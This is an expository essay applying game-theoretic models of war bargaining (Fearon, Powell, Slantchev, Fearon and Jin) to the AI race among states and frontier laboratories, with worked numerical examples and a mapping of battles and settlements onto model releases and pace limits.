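# Bargaining-while-fighting models of war applied to the AI race

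## Why rivals fight when both would gain from a deal

In international relations, bargaining-while-fighting models are mathematical accounts of a war between two rivals who disagree about which of them is stronger. The rivals fight, revise their opinions based on the results, and settle once both prefer the proposed deal to another battle. Political scientists developed most of the early versions around 2000 to explain how wars end as well as how they start. The same reasoning might apply to the competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies spend heavily to get ahead of rivals whose strength they can only estimate, and an agreement to slow down might suit all of them better than continuing.

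### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that most accounts of the causes of war don't explain why wars keep happening even though they destroy lives and money. The common explanation that each government expects to gain more from war than it will lose may be true, but it explains very little, because the governments could have agreed beforehand on roughly the outcome that the war would produce and avoided those losses. Powell (2006) compared what the two sides are dividing to a pie. Fighting usually destroys part of the pie, so some division of the original would normally have given each side more than it ends up with.

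Suppose sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, and a deal would give A a share $x$ and B the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability $p$ and B wins everything with probability $1 - p$. War costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$, both measured as fractions of the prize, so on average it is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. A prefers a deal to war if $x > p - c_A$, and B prefers one if $1 - x > 1 - p - c_B$, or equivalently $x < p + c_B$. Both sides therefore prefer any division between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$ to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and they always exist because both costs are above zero.

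Suppose two sides, A and B, are equally likely to win a war over a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. A will take any share above 0.4, and B will let A have any share below 0.6, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight.

If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width stays the same. Relative strength determines who gets the larger share but not whether there is a war, a point that *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025), a short survey of the field, stresses. The width depends on the two sides' costs of fighting, which Fearon measures relative to the value of winning. If the stakes double and the damage stays the same, each cost falls to 0.05 of the prize, and the range at even odds shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. Rivals who value winning more therefore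 have less room for a deal, though on these assumptions they always have some.

The assumptions are mild. There is one true probability that A would win, whatever the two sides believe. Neither side prefers a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And the sides can divide the prize. An indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting, but Fearon finds this a weak explanation of war because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

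### Private information

Rivals may fail to find a deal that suits both because each has private information, which is something it knows about itself and the other side does not, such as the quality of its troops or the losses it would accept to win. Suppose the two rivals with equal chances from the earlier example each believe their own chance of winning is 0.7. After subtracting its cost of 0.1, each values war at 0.6 and refuses anything less, so together they demand 1.2 from a prize worth 1. If each instead put its chance at 0.55, each would hold out for 0.45, and any split that gave each side between 0.45 and 0.55 would still be acceptable to both. No acceptable split remains only when the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus both costs, which in this example is 1.2.

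Two competent governments might both expect to win because they are overconfident, or because battles are hard to predict and they read the same facts differently. Fearon set both explanations aside as departures from full rationality. He was following the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probabilities. On that view, only a difference in information can explain the disagreement. This is a strict standard, and many real disagreements seem to fail it. Theorists who relax it allow for differing priors, which are starting beliefs that differ even though neither side has evidence the other lacks. Rivals with differing priors cannot resolve their disagreement by sharing private information.

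Secrets alone do not explain a war, because two sides that would both lose by fighting have good reason to compare notes first, agree on the odds and split the prize accordingly. In Fearon's account, they fail to do so because each side also wants a large share, which gives it a motive to misrepresent its strength. Suppose B could simply announce how hard it would fight, and A demanded less from a B that sounded determined. Every B, determined or not, would then make the same fierce announcement, and A would learn nothing from it. A will believe the message only if B does something that a less determined B would not find worthwhile, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. Several such actions themselves make war more likely.

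Russia and Japan in 1904 are Fearon's example of rivals who misjudged relative strength. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at one half if it attacked at once, so their estimated chances of winning added up to well over 1. Japan's estimate was better informed. Its intelligence service had closely studied the Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their own largely untested army. Most historians think the Japanese government would have compromised over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia, confident in its position, offered no real concessions. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a rival's boasts about its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

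War can also break out between sides that agree on the odds. Suppose each would win half the time, but A does not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3 of the prize. These two possible versions of B, which A cannot tell apart, are called types. The tougher type will concede up to 0.6 of the prize before it fights, and the softer type up to 0.8. A can safely demand 0.6, or demand 0.8 and risk a war that is worth only 0.4 to it. The larger demand is the better bet whenever A thinks B is more likely than not to be the softer type. If B turns out to be the tougher type, they fight, even though A reasoned correctly and both would have preferred an even split. An outside observer could hardly have predicted the war, because, as Lake and Wan note, whatever rivals cannot find out about each other is usually hidden from everyone else too.

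### Commitment problems

The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers in a place without an effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Each knows this about the other, so neither can trust a promise of peace. The threat of punishment in later rounds, which is the usual remedy for cheating, does not help here because the first betrayal kills the victim.

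The same thing happens between states when there is a large advantage in attacking first. If war still costs each side 0.1, and whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.65, each side expects 0.55 from a surprise attack and will keep the peace only in return for at least that much. Together they want 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, worth 1. An even split would still leave both better off than a war they began at the same moment, but neither could trust the other to honour it. A rival whose power is growing creates a similar problem because it cannot commit now to not demanding more later.

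Whether a war began because of private information or a commitment problem matters a great deal for any theory in which fighting is a way of learning. A few battles may reveal private information that diplomacy could not, but if the cause was a commitment problem, both sides may learn a good deal from fighting and still be no more able to trust each other. In a later paper, *Fighting rather than bargaining*, Fearon points out that a war of pure mistrust should end only when one side defeats the other or when an outside change, such as third-party intervention, makes agreements enforceable. He also recognizes that mistrust is a poor explanation for some long wars, since many end in negotiated settlements that the combatants often seem to have reached by learning from the fighting.

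### From a costly lottery to a costly process

Fearon's 1995 model does not allow for such learning because it treats war as a single event in which the sides stop negotiating, a chance draw picks the winner, and both suffer losses. Models of this kind are called costly-lottery models. They explain well enough why a war begins, but only the draw can end a war in them.

Nearly all real wars end because the states agree to stop, not because one can no longer fight, as Wagner (2000) observed in *Bargaining and War*. He concluded that if the sides are going to reach an agreement anyway, a theory of war has to explain why they must fight first, and that fighting is part of bargaining rather than an alternative to it. A model in which bargaining ends once fighting starts cannot explain this, because it leaves out the settlement.

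According to Wikisum's *Wagner*, an old set of graduate students' notes that quotes the article at length, Wagner thought it empty to treat the lottery as shorthand, with $p$ and the costs summing up what each side expects from the whole conflict, including the eventual peace talks. The model would then give no basis for the expectations on which everything in it depends. His objection seems fair, because someone would still have to explain where the peace terms included in $p$ came from.

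Wagner's alternative borrows from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who distinguished absolute war, a fight until one side is disarmed, from the more limited wars that states usually wage. According to the notes, Wagner argues that both sides bargain based on how they think an absolute war would end, but neither knows, and their expectations differ. Limited fighting is "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about that outcome, so a battle may matter more for the information it provides than for the territory won or lost.

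Models built on this idea are called costly-process models. They treat war as a series of rounds. Both sides lose something in each round, and between rounds they can make offers and settle. They can also fight to the end, which Fearon (2021) treats as the main difference between war and haggling in a market, because an army can take the goods, whereas a buyer gets them only if the seller agrees to a price. The war therefore ends in either a settlement or a collapse, in which one side can no longer resist. In Fearon's model, if the sides cannot commit themselves to deals that they would regret after learning more, they may fight for long stretches without exchanging a serious offer, even though they can negotiate. He finds this pattern in most wars between states and most civil wars.

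The change of model sharpens the original puzzle. Slantchev, who like Powell later solved a full model of bargaining during war, asks why the sides delay a settlement at all if every day of fighting leaves them worse off. Lake and Wan's general answer is that wars can end once the problem that caused them is resolved. For wars that began because of private information, the sides have to learn more about each other.

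### What it means to update a belief

Updating a belief means changing how likely one thinks something is by the amount that new evidence warrants. The rule for doing this is Bayes' theorem, under which evidence raises the probability of whichever possibility made that evidence more likely. Suppose A thinks its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong rival would win a given battle 70 percent of the time, and a weak one 40 percent. Out of 100 imagined cases, 50 have a strong rival, who wins in 35 of them, and 50 have a weak rival, who wins in 20. Strong rivals therefore account for 35 of the 55 victories, so if the rival wins a battle, A should put the chance that it faces a strong one at about 64 percent. A second victory would raise it to about 75 percent.

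A cannot be certain which type it faces after a single battle, because weak armies sometimes win. Some events provide no evidence. If both types had been equally likely to win, A would have learned nothing from the victory about which one it faced, however dramatic the battle.

The sides also don't need to agree fully on their chances to reach a deal. In the earlier example, each rival began by putting its own chance of victory at 0.7, so the two estimates summed to 1.4. Once fighting has brought the sum below 1.2, both sides prefer some split to fighting on, even though each may still think it will probably win. This assumes that leaders reason well about evidence, and Lake and Wan call doubts about decision-makers' rationality the theory's major challenge.

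### The contestants in the AI race

The United States and China compete over AI for economic and military advantage. At the same time, the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, compete for customers, investment and the technical lead. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A state or laboratory is racing if it develops AI at full speed, and pacing if it limits the growth of its systems' capabilities to a rate that safety work can match. An agreement among rivals to pace is the most natural candidate for a settlement.

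Fearon's puzzle about war also applies to the AI race. If racing wastes resources, or raises the chance of a disaster that would harm every competitor, then there should be some way to slow down and divide the gains from AI that leaves them all better off than racing. The rivals may fail to reach such a deal because each overrates its own prospects and has reason to exaggerate them, or because none could trust the others to slow down. In war, rivals sometimes overcome the first problem by learning from battles. Can AI rivals likewise learn enough from racing to accept a settlement?

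## How battles and refused offers change beliefs

A government at war can learn about its enemy from how well the enemy holds up in battle and from whether it rejects the terms offered. Robert Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004) combines both kinds of learning in a model simple enough to follow round by round.

### One round of Powell's model

Powell's two states are S, which is satisfied with the status quo, and D, which is dissatisfied and would rather fight than accept it. Only D knows how strong it is and what fighting costs it, and S makes all the offers.

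A round begins when S proposes a share of the prize for D. If D accepts, the war ends and the division is final. If D refuses, they fight a battle, which costs S an amount $s$ and D an amount $d$. During the battle, S collapses with probability $k_S$ and D with probability $k_D$. If only one side collapses, the other takes the whole prize. If neither collapses, the next round begins.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each battle lowers each side's payoff by 0.02. A strong D has a 0.1 chance of collapsing in each round, and a weak D has a 0.3 chance. S thinks D is equally likely to be strong or weak. If D does not collapse in a round, S collapses with probability one third. Neither side discounts future payoffs.

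In any round, a strong D that never settles wins the war with probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and loses it with probability 0.1, so it wins three such wars out of four. They last 2.5 rounds on average and cost D 0.05, which makes a fight to the end worth 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 to it. The general formula for this example is

$$V_D = \frac{(1-k_D)\,k_S - d}{k_D + (1-k_D)\,k_S}$$

and for a weak D it gives 0.40. S can expect 0.20 from fighting a strong D to the end and 0.525 from fighting a weak one. The bargaining range, measured as D's share, therefore runs from 0.70 to 0.80 if D is strong and from 0.40 to 0.475 if D is weak.

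S could offer 0.70 at once, which either type of D would accept, and keep 0.30 without a battle. But at even odds S can expect about 0.36 just from fighting to the end, so it offers less and hopes that D is weak.

A weak D knows that better offers will follow if it holds out, and it has to decide whether they are worth a battle. If it expects 0.70 in the next round, refusing today gives it a 0.23 chance of winning outright and a 0.47 chance of surviving to collect the 0.70. After subtracting the cost of the battle, refusing is worth 0.54, so a weak D will accept 0.54 in the round before S offers 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.47 one round earlier and 0.43 one round before that. The offers rise over time because a weak D has fewer battles left to survive before the generous last offer, which gives it more reason to wait, so S has to offer more to end the war now.

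Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, solve a two-type model closely related to Powell's. Under their method, the example unfolds as follows if neither side collapses along the way.

| Round | S's offer to D | S's belief that D is strong | Chance that a weak D accepts | Chance of a settlement in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 50% | 37% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 67% | 35% | 12% |
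| 3 | 0.54 | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 100% | – | 100% |

A strong D refuses any offer below 0.70, because fighting on is worth that much to it. A weak D settles by the third round and gets no more than 0.54. This is screening, in which S makes offers that weaker types accept and stronger types refuse. With more than two types, the weakest still leave the war first and on the worst terms.

A weak D accepts the early offers only some of the time. If it always accepted the first one, a refusal would prove that D was strong and S would offer 0.70 in the next round, so a weak D would do better to refuse. If it never accepted, S would have no reason to make the offer. Because a weak D sometimes refuses, a refusal makes S think D is more likely to be strong but doesn't prove it.

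### What a battle teaches and what a refusal teaches

S's belief that D is strong rises from 50 to 67 percent between the first two rounds of the example. Part of the rise comes from D's refusal of the offer, and the rest comes from D's survival in the battle.

Suppose first that S learns only from battles. A strong D survives a round with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.7, so each round that D survives multiplies the odds that it is strong by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. After three such rounds the odds are (0.9/0.7)³, or 2.13 to 1, and S should think D strong with a probability of about 68 percent. Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, give a version of this rule for fighting that goes on without breaks. If weak rivals collapse at a rate $\beta_W$ and strong ones at a lower rate $\beta_S$, and S began by thinking its rival weak with probability $q_0$, then after fighting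 for a time $t$ without a collapse it should put that probability at

$$q_t = \frac{q_0}{q_0 + (1-q_0)\,e^{(\beta_W-\beta_S)\,t}}$$

Only the gap between the two rates matters.

Suppose that before the first battle S makes an offer that a strong D would certainly refuse and a weak D would accept half the time. A refusal doubles the odds that D is strong and raises S's belief from 50 to 67 percent, almost as much as three battles would. One refusal and one survived battle together bring the odds to 2 × 1.29, or 2.57 to 1, which is a belief of about 72 percent.

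How much S learns from a refusal depends on the offer, and S learns nothing if neither type would have accepted it. If S had proposed a share of 0.1, for example, both types would have refused and S's beliefs would not have changed.

### Doubts about costs and doubts about strength

Battles are slow and destructive, while offers take little time and destroy nothing. According to Powell, whether S could learn everything it needs by making a quick series of offers before anyone fights depends on what S does not know.

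Suppose S knows how strong D is but not how much D loses in each battle. Both types of D collapse with probability 0.1 in a round, but a tough D loses 0.02 per battle and a soft D loses 0.10. By the formula above, the tough type accepts no less than 0.70 and the soft type no less than 0.50. S can expect only 0.20 from fighting either type, so it gains from settling even if it has to give D 0.70.

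S would like to try 0.50 first, but after a refusal it would conclude that it faced the tough type and immediately raise the offer to 0.70. A soft D expects this and refuses 0.50 too, since the next offer is only a moment away. S may as well offer close to 0.70 at the start. Economists call this reasoning the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist that cannot commit to a high price will soon sell at a low one. In Powell's Proposition 3, the chance that the two sides fight even one battle approaches zero as the number of offers S can make beforehand increases.

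His Proposition 4 deals with doubts about strength. A weak D, like a soft one, will refuse anything much below 0.70 if it need not fight before the next offer. But here S will not offer 0.70, because D may well be weak, and S would do much better by fighting a weak D. So there is some chance that the two sides will fight at least one battle, however many offers S can make first, unless S already thinks a strong D so likely that its first offer satisfies the strongest type.

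The difference arises because D's private costs matter only to D, while D's weakness also increases what S can expect from the war. Fearon and Jin compare S to the buyer of a used car whose seller knows whether the car is good. The more eagerly the seller accepts a price, the more the buyer should worry about having offered too much. A battle helps because a weak D that poses as strong might not survive it.

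### Slantchev's model and the principle of convergence

In Powell's model, S can only become less confident while the war continues, because each refusal and each battle that D survives makes D look stronger. Real governments, however, often become more ambitious after a victory. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) allows for this by giving both sides something to win and lose during the war.

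In his model, the sides fight over a row of objectives, one battle at a time. The winner of each battle takes one objective from the loser, and a side that takes them all wins the war and the whole prize. One side knows the odds in each battle and the other does not. The uninformed side thinks its rival may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, which would make its own chance of winning each battle high, middling or low. The two sides take turns making offers, and a side that refuses one must fight a battle and then make the next offer. Both lose something in every round of fighting and value future gains less than present ones. If neither had private information, they would settle at once, so all the fighting in the model comes from uncertainty.

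The uninformed side can learn from battles and negotiations, but each can mislead it in a different way. A weak army cannot fake a series of victories, but it can win a battle by luck, and no number of battles will completely rule out any of the three types. An offer or refusal can rule out types that would never make it, but a weak government can make the same bold demands as a strong one.

Suppose the uninformed side knows that its rival is not weak, and sees a 10 percent chance that the rival is very strong and a 90 percent chance that it is moderately strong. It would win a battle against a very strong rival 15 percent of the time and against a moderately strong one 75 percent of the time. Its 10 percent estimate should fall to about 2 percent if it wins and rise to about 27 percent if it loses. The evidence can also conflict, as when a rival refuses a reasonable offer, which suggests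 strength, and then loses the next battle.

A battle also changes the terms of any settlement, because it brings one side closer to complete victory. Both effects make it better for a state to negotiate just after winning a battle. In some cases, a very strong state would settle after winning a battle but keep fighting after losing one. Slantchev sees this as an explanation for why states scramble to gain ground just before an armistice.

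He concludes that fighting stops being useful once the sides can learn nothing more from it, which happens when they agree closely enough on how likely each outcome of the war is. He calls this the principle of convergence. Two governments that both give one side a 70 percent chance of winning can settle, even though neither knows who would win if they kept fighting.

If a state can end a war without expecting defeat, it can also start one without expecting victory. A weak state may attack a stronger one that it has no hope of defeating, provided the stronger state overestimates it. A short war then brings the weak state better terms than it could have got if its rival had known its true strength. The same uncertainty hurts a strong state, which has to suffer the losses of fighting to prove that it is not bluffing. Slantchev therefore expects strong states to welcome transparency and weaker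 ones to resist it.

He also notes that innovation during the war can disrupt the learning. A state that becomes stronger will ask for more, which may prolong the fighting, but an opponent that can no longer keep up may give in sooner.

### Do offers teach more than battles?

Wagner argued that fighting can provide information that bargaining cannot. Slantchev agreed but thought Wagner had overstated the case. In the solution Slantchev published in 2003, the uninformed side needs at most two battles to learn how strong its rival is. It opens with an offer that only a weak rival accepts. If the rival refuses, they fight, and then the rival makes a proposal. A moderately strong rival asks for something acceptable, while a very strong one demands far too much in order to prove its strength. After the second battle, the uninformed side makes an offer that the very strong rival accepts, and the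 war ends. The uninformed side learns the rival's strength from its refusals and demands as well as from the battles, which would not reveal as much on their own.

Slantchev acknowledged that this result depends partly on his rules, which require a side that refuses an offer to make one of its own. Real governments can choose not to make an offer, and he suggested that they often delay peace talks because their proposals would reveal so much.

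The solution also contained a mistake, which Slantchev (2006) explained in a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*. In the original solution, only the moderately strong type makes the acceptable proposal, so the uninformed side should know at once which type it faces when it receives that proposal. Slantchev's calculation had left the uninformed side believing that its rival might still be very strong, and therefore willing to concede more than it should.

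With the mistake corrected, the moderately strong type gets less if it reveals its strength honestly, so it has more reason to imitate the very strong one. If the sides are very patient, waiting another round reduces its payoff only slightly, and both types make demands that they know the other side will refuse. The types separate cleanly only if the very strong type is patient enough to hold out and the moderately strong type is impatient enough to give in. Sometimes no degree of patience satisfies both conditions. In one of Slantchev's numerical examples, the uninformed side is one objective past the halfway point. A moderately strong rival would get 0.26 of the prize by making an acceptable proposal. It can expect 0.56 if it instead makes a demand that the other side will refuse, fights a battle and then accepts the other side's next offer.

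Slantchev maintains that his substantive conclusions still hold, namely that beliefs converge, more patient sides fight for longer, and behaviour at the negotiating table is more informative than battle. The last conclusion seems to hold in a narrower form, because when the sides are very patient, the demands of the side with private information reveal nothing, and only its answers to the other side's offers help to reveal what it knows.

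### Why the learning can take years

If offers and refusals are so informative, and governments can exchange offers in a day, it is hard to explain why wars last for years. Powell shows that the sides may have to fight at least one battle, but this does not explain long wars because he fixed the length of a battle. If battles are short, or the sides can talk while they fight, one battle might take very little time.

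Fearon and Jin take up this objection by letting the time between offers shrink. In their model a government makes offers to a rebel group, though the two sides could equally be states. Fearon and Jin calculate how long a war lasts once it has started. In the examples below, the government initially believes there is a 75 percent chance that the rebels are weak.

| What the government does not know | Offers per year | Average war | Longest possible war |
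|---|---|---|---|
| The rebels' costs | 12 | 2 months | 3 months |
| The rebels' costs | 365 | a few days | 3 days |
| Whether the rebels would win 51% or 49% of wars fought to the end | 12 | 4.4 months | 9 months |
| Whether it can defeat the rebels, if weak ones last a year on average and strong ones for ever | 12 | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| The same | 52 | 1.0 years | 2.7 years |
| The same, if weak ones last three years on average | 12 | 3.4 years | 8.7 years |
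| The same | 52 | 3.0 years | 8.5 years |

When the uncertainty is about costs, more frequent offers shorten the war to almost nothing, which is consistent with the objection. When it is about strength, switching from monthly to weekly offers shortens the war only slightly.

The first example in this section shows what causes the delay. In its third round S offers 0.54, which only a weak D accepts, and keeps 0.46. Acceptance therefore reveals that D is weak, and S could expect 0.525 from fighting a weak D to the end, so S then has reason to regret the offer. S makes it anyway because it has to raise its offers gradually to what a strong D would accept. When offers are frequent, S makes many that it would regret if D accepted, and it would not keep making them if a weak D were likely to accept. A weak D must therefore refuse nearly all of them, as a strong D does. Since both types refuse nearly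 every offer, a refusal is weak evidence of which type S faces, and S's belief hardly changes for months or years.

The chance of a settlement therefore follows a U shape. It is high at the start, when a weak rival may take an early offer. It then drops and stays low for a long period, and rises sharply near the end, once S is almost convinced that its rival is strong. The short example shows a mild version of this, with chances of 18, 12, 20 and finally 100 percent.

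Fearon and Jin also derive the approximate time that S spends making offers it would regret:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{\ln(1/A)}{\rho + \lambda_w}$$

Here $\rho$ is the rate at which the sides discount the future, $\lambda_w$ is the rate at which a weak rival collapses, and $A$ is the joint gain from settling with a weak rival divided by the difference between what strong and weak rivals hold out for. If both types are equally likely to survive the fighting, so that S can learn only from refusals, the longest possible war approaches $2\hat{T}$ as offers become more frequent. If strong rivals are more likely to survive, the limit is at most $\hat{T}$. Informative battles shorten the longest wars but make a war more likely to begin, because a weak rival refuses the first few offers more often. Fearon and Jin admit they do not fully understand why.

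All this assumes that an accepted deal is binding. If it is not, S can go back to war whenever an acceptance shows that D is weak. In the example, if a weak D took the 0.54, S would resume the war and D might end up with only 0.40. Knowing this, a weak D also refuses, so S can learn only from D's survival. S should keep fighting until it is at least 75 percent sure that D is strong, which takes five battles, and neither side has any reason to make a serious offer until then. Binding deals would have allowed a settlement after three battles at most, although with collapse risks this high, most wars would end on the battlefield before then.

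In earlier work, Fearon concluded that private information could not sustain a long war between sides able to make binding deals, because rapid offers would end it almost at once. He and Jin now acknowledge that his analysis of that case was incorrect, and Baliga and Sjöström reach the same conclusion with a more general argument. S and a strong D can each guarantee themselves the value of fighting to the end. In the example, these values are about 0.36 and 0.70, which add up to more than the whole prize. S therefore cannot be willing to offer enough at the start for a strong D to accept, and if D is strong, they must fight for some time before S will. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this holds in every equilibrium of the model, however quickly S can make offers.

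Even a mediator with the power to enforce a deal could not always prevent the fighting. Fearon and Jin calculate that no mediator could guarantee peace in the example if S thought D was more than 31 percent likely to be weak, unless someone forced S into a deal it expected to be worse than war.

The reply to the objection is logically convincing because it shows that quick offers need not bring quick learning, but it does not establish that real wars last for this reason. Since 1945, the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months and the median civil war eight years. Fearon and Jin's model can produce wars of several years, but partly by assuming that even weak rebels would hold out for a year or more, and they describe it as too simple to fit to data. They suspect that many civil wars last so long because neither side can trust the other to share power.

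### When beliefs change and demands do not

A more radical criticism concerns the timing of offers. In the models of Powell and Slantchev, a side that refuses an offer must wait a fixed time, or fight a battle, before it hears another, which gives it a reason to accept a reasonable offer now. Langlois and Langlois (2011), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, remove the fixed delay and let each side change its offer, or accept the other's, at any moment during the fighting. They argue that this differs from having very short turns, because even a short turn makes the side that refuses wait for the next one.

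With this freedom, the rivals no longer make larger and larger concessions. Each sticks to an extreme demand until much of the war is over, hoping that the other will give in. Uncertainty falls over time, but they do not use what they have learned to narrow their differences.

Langlois and Langlois's argument is limited because it leaves out uncertainty about military capabilities, the kind of uncertainty that keeps wars going in the models of Powell and of Fearon and Jin. They cast doubt on the expectation that offers will move closer together as beliefs do.

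Rivals are similarly stubborn in Fearon and Jin's model, but for a different reason. Without binding deals, a concession would look like weakness and invite further demands. Fearon and Jin find support in Dan Reiter's (2009) study of 22 decisions about whether to end major wars, in which leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. Unchanged demands are therefore weak evidence that a government has learned nothing, since it may have changed its mind about the war but be afraid to let its enemy know.

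## What stands for a battle, an offer and a settlement in the AI race

Powell and Slantchev both describe two sides that fight over a prize in rounds, lose something in each round and can settle before the next. The AI race has no battles, so anyone applying these models to it must first decide what counts as one.

### The translation

The table below gives a counterpart for each element of the models, first in competition between states such as the United States and China, then between the frontier laboratories. In the table, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that a state could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. The disaster hazard is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that harms every competitor, not only the one that caused it.

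| In the war models | Between states | Between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Economic and military dominance, at the extreme a decisive strategic advantage | The market for advanced AI and the profits from it |
| Round of fighting | A period of building computing capacity and training better systems | One cycle of training and releasing a model |
| Result of the round | The gap between the two countries' best systems | Test scores, sales, customers won or lost |
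| Offer | A proposed treaty or set of limits | A proposed joint limit, licence or purchase |
| Cost of a round | Public money, diverted talent and the disaster hazard | Spending on chips, power and staff, and the same hazard |
| Collapse | A country can no longer train systems near the frontier | A laboratory runs out of money or gives up frontier work |
| Settlement | A limit on pace, shared technology or a division of influence | A limit on pace, shared technology, a division of markets or a merger |

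Some of these correspondences come from published work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats a decisive strategic advantage as the most extreme thing a state might win through AI. Patell and Guest doubt that a state could attain it, because it would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation to a bearable level. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance of attaining it above 50 percent if one country alone develops an AI system far more capable than people. A reader who commented on the essay put it below 10 percent. This disagreement matters for bargaining because the more the racers think they could win, the fewer deals they will prefer to racing.

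The disaster hazard and the limit on pace have a precedent in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). In its simple model, two blocs can coordinate or race at full speed, and racing carries a significant risk of a catastrophe that would badly harm both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that a race to superintelligence, like other arms races, would draw resources away from more useful work. It presents a hopeful view of a treaty whose terms each state could verify.

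The remaining entries for states, and nearly all of those for firms, are original analogies not based on any published model. The weakest is probably the one between a battle and a release. An army wins a battle by beating the other army, so the result compares the two directly, but two rival laboratories can each train an excellent model and then have to work out how the models compare. A battle also brings one side closer to final victory, while a release does so only if it wins customers, money or a lasting lead.

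Collapse also fits the AI race badly. In Powell's model the survivor takes the whole prize, but if a laboratory ran out of money, its customers and staff would go to several competitors.

The contest between laboratories and the contest between the United States and China also overlap. Patell and Guest note that the US government has awarded contracts worth up to 200 million dollars to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A single release by an American laboratory may therefore count as a result in both contests. A deal among American laboratories to slow down would also change the odds between the United States and China.

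### How far others have applied war theory to AI

Several writers have used theories of war to ask whether the AI race will cause a war, rather than treating the race itself as the war. Delaney starts from Fearon's two causes of war, private information and commitment problems. As an example of a state exaggerating its strength, Delaney says the Soviet Union reportedly had the same fighter planes circle back and fly over military parades again.

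Delaney argues that AI development involves much private information of this kind. Satellites can show what weapons a rival has and roughly how much computing capacity its data centres hold, but not which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do. Outsiders will know even less if developers start keeping their best models internal for longer. Spies inside the leading project could supply much of the missing information. Delaney thinks more openness would probably make war less likely, though a state that learned more about its rival's progress might also become more alarmed. Delaney considers commitment problems a greater danger than private information.

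The argument about hidden algorithms applies equally when the contest is the race itself. A laggard that cannot see what the leader has built does not know how likely it is to catch up. But Delaney explains only why the rivals would disagree, and a learning model also has to explain how racing would bring their estimates closer together.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the simplest version of the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated, so they end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the race less stable, but the growing risk of a disaster that threatens both states could make cooperation possible. In a standard prisoner's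 dilemma the players already know each other's payoffs, so they have nothing to learn from a round of competition. They start to cooperate when the payoffs change, whereas rivals in a costly-process model can settle because their beliefs have changed.

Other researchers study AI systems as the bargainers. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, might fight when they would all prefer some other outcome. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. Clifton gives three main causes, two of which are Fearon's. The third is miscoordination, in which each side commits to a demand before it knows what the other has committed to, and the demands are incompatible. For example,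 one system might commit to accepting no less than 60 percent of a resource while the other commits to no less than 70 percent.

Clifton's full list also includes a prize that the parties can neither divide nor assign by lottery, and two causes that Clifton considers unlikely. The parties might settle into a bad pattern of behaviour when a better one is available, or one party might refuse to cooperate because it fears that the other will punish cooperation. Clifton argues informally that the list is complete for rational agents whose conflict leaves them all worse off. A party that enjoys harming its rival, or would rather punish it forever than compromise, might lose nothing by fighting, so there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

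The taxonomy therefore concerns bargaining between AI systems, whereas in the AI race governments and companies bargain with each other and compete over AI. Its account of disclosure is still relevant. One side might be willing to prove its military strength to get a better deal, but not if the proof revealed the details of a secret weapon. Advanced AI systems might solve this by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the deal requires. Early systems might lack this ability, or might fall behind a rival while developing it. A laboratory faces a similar problem if it wants to show competitors how capable an unreleased model is without showing them how to build it.

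*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise names private information as a cause of conflict between AI agents. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* leaves out private information and concentrates on the commitments AI systems might make before bargaining. DiGiovanni expects real systems to have private information but doubts that it would change which precautions against conflict are most promising.

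### What the racers could agree to

In the war models, a settlement divides the prize and ends the war. A joint limit on pace does neither, since the racers keep competing, but more slowly, and one of them may still win. But the limit can be treated as a settlement if each side's chance of winning under it counts as that side's share of the prize. A limit that slowed the leader more than the laggard would raise the laggard's chance, much as a more favorable peace treaty would give a country more territory.

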